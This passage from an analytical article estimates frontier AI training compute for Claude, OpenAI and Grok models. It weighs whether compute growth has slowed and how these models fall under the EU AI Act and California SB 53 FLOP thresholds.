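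The episode is also a reason to treat outside estimates with caution. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of Claude Opus 4.x at 3e26 FLOP, which is at least three times too high if those models are among the ones Anthropic meant. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for the older Claude Opus 4 now looks high too. Anthropic's disclosure therefore widened the gap with the trend.

OpenAI's recent models are harder to place against the trend. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026 and then used a backlog of spare compute and research ideas for a series of larger runs. The timing matches OpenAI's own loss data, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyze in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 base models, log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by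 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

A faster fall in loss can't be converted into FLOP, because better training methods also lower the loss. Nesov estimates that new methods in 2026 had the same effect as about three times as much compute. Loss curves also don't reflect any growth in RL, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, as Kaplan notes. OpenAI's data therefore support a restart in 2026 but don't show how large its runs became.

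SpaceXAI hasn't publicly extended its own record. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article from early December, reports that Grok 5, which Musk had planned for the first quarter of 2026, is still unreleased and that several versions of Grok 4.8 are in beta testing. In April, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

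Grok 3's estimates give a rough idea of what those two would need. The table assumes that Grok 3 has 3 trillion parameters and took 3e26 FLOP to pretrain, and that the new models use the same share of their parameters for each token:

| Model size | Same number of tokens as Grok 3 | Tokens increased in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 6e26 | 1.2e27 |
| 10 trillion | 1.0e27 | 3.3e27 |

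Only the largest case comes close to the 4x line for December 2026, and it excludes RL. Running seven models on one cluster also divides the chips among them.

A real slowdown is therefore the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap. Frontier training compute has kept growing 4x a year since GPT-4 only if some company has secretly trained a model with at least 3.7e27 FLOP. It is possible that OpenAI or Google has done this, but 3.7e27 FLOP is 2.5 times what Nesov expects Anthropic to use in its next big run. In 2025, You expected no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. If the largest run to date used 1e27 FLOP, training compute has grown 2.8x a year since GPT-4.

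The number of large models shows a similar pattern. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected a median of about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, assuming that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6x a year. Its conservative scenario had about 10 and its aggressive scenario about 80. Nobody can check the total because many developers withhold their compute figures, but Anthropic's statement excludes most of the company's 2026 models from the count.

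### What the compute bought

Critics say xAI made up for weaker methods with hardware. "They kind of tried to brute force their way to a result," Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer, adding that algorithms are hard while money is "costly, but easy". According to the article, Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller, and it had more pretraining data than any other model, though xAI has never published a token count.

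The compute estimates support part of this. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so if its later training was modest, Grok 4 used at least two to six times as much total compute as GPT-5, depending on which GPT-4.5 estimate is right. But a twofold advantage equals only about half a year of trend growth, and modestly better methods could cancel it. A company with more compute and somewhat weaker methods would then get similar scores, so the scores don't show that the extra compute was wasted. Matching OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-2025 was also a return on xAI's spending, since the company was founded only in 2023.

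xAI's nearest thing to an answer came before the criticism. The sixfold efficiency gain in its launch post for Grok 4, if accurate, came from the kind of work Lohn found missing. The post didn't say what the baseline was, so the gain may only have brought xAI level with its rivals.

Asked in November 2026 whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said no and called the Claude model a masterpiece, according to 凤凰网, but predicted that Grok 5 would surpass it, perhaps within two or three months. He also said that a team had spent six to eight months rewriting the company's software for training, RL and inference from scratch, which suggests that xAI didn't think more chips would be enough. The comparison doesn't prove that a model trained with less compute was better, though, because Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 may be one of the exceptions above 1e26 FLOP.

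### Legal thresholds

The EU AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 1e26 FLOP and counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and RL.

Both models cross both thresholds on every estimate based on hardware or on Grok 2. The lowest of these estimates for Grok 3 is 1.1e26 FLOP, based on 200 million GPU-hours at 15% utilization. If Grok 4 shares Grok 3's base model, its total is higher. Grok 3 would fall between the thresholds on only one reading, which takes the unnamed "state-of-the-art" model in xAI's launch post to be DeepSeek-V3 and gives 4e25 FLOP.

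How training compute is counted matters more for Grok 4. Its RL stage alone, at 6e25 to 1e26 FLOP, would exceed the EU's threshold but probably not California's. The RL stage and base model together exceed both.

As methods improve, a fixed threshold can also capture older models and miss newer ones. Grok 3, from February 2025, is above 1e26 FLOP, while most of the Claude models released in 2026 are at or below it. backslashN calls this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a developer could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to attract attention. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3e26 FLOP and newer methods cut that by a factor of three, matching it would still take about 1e26 FLOP.
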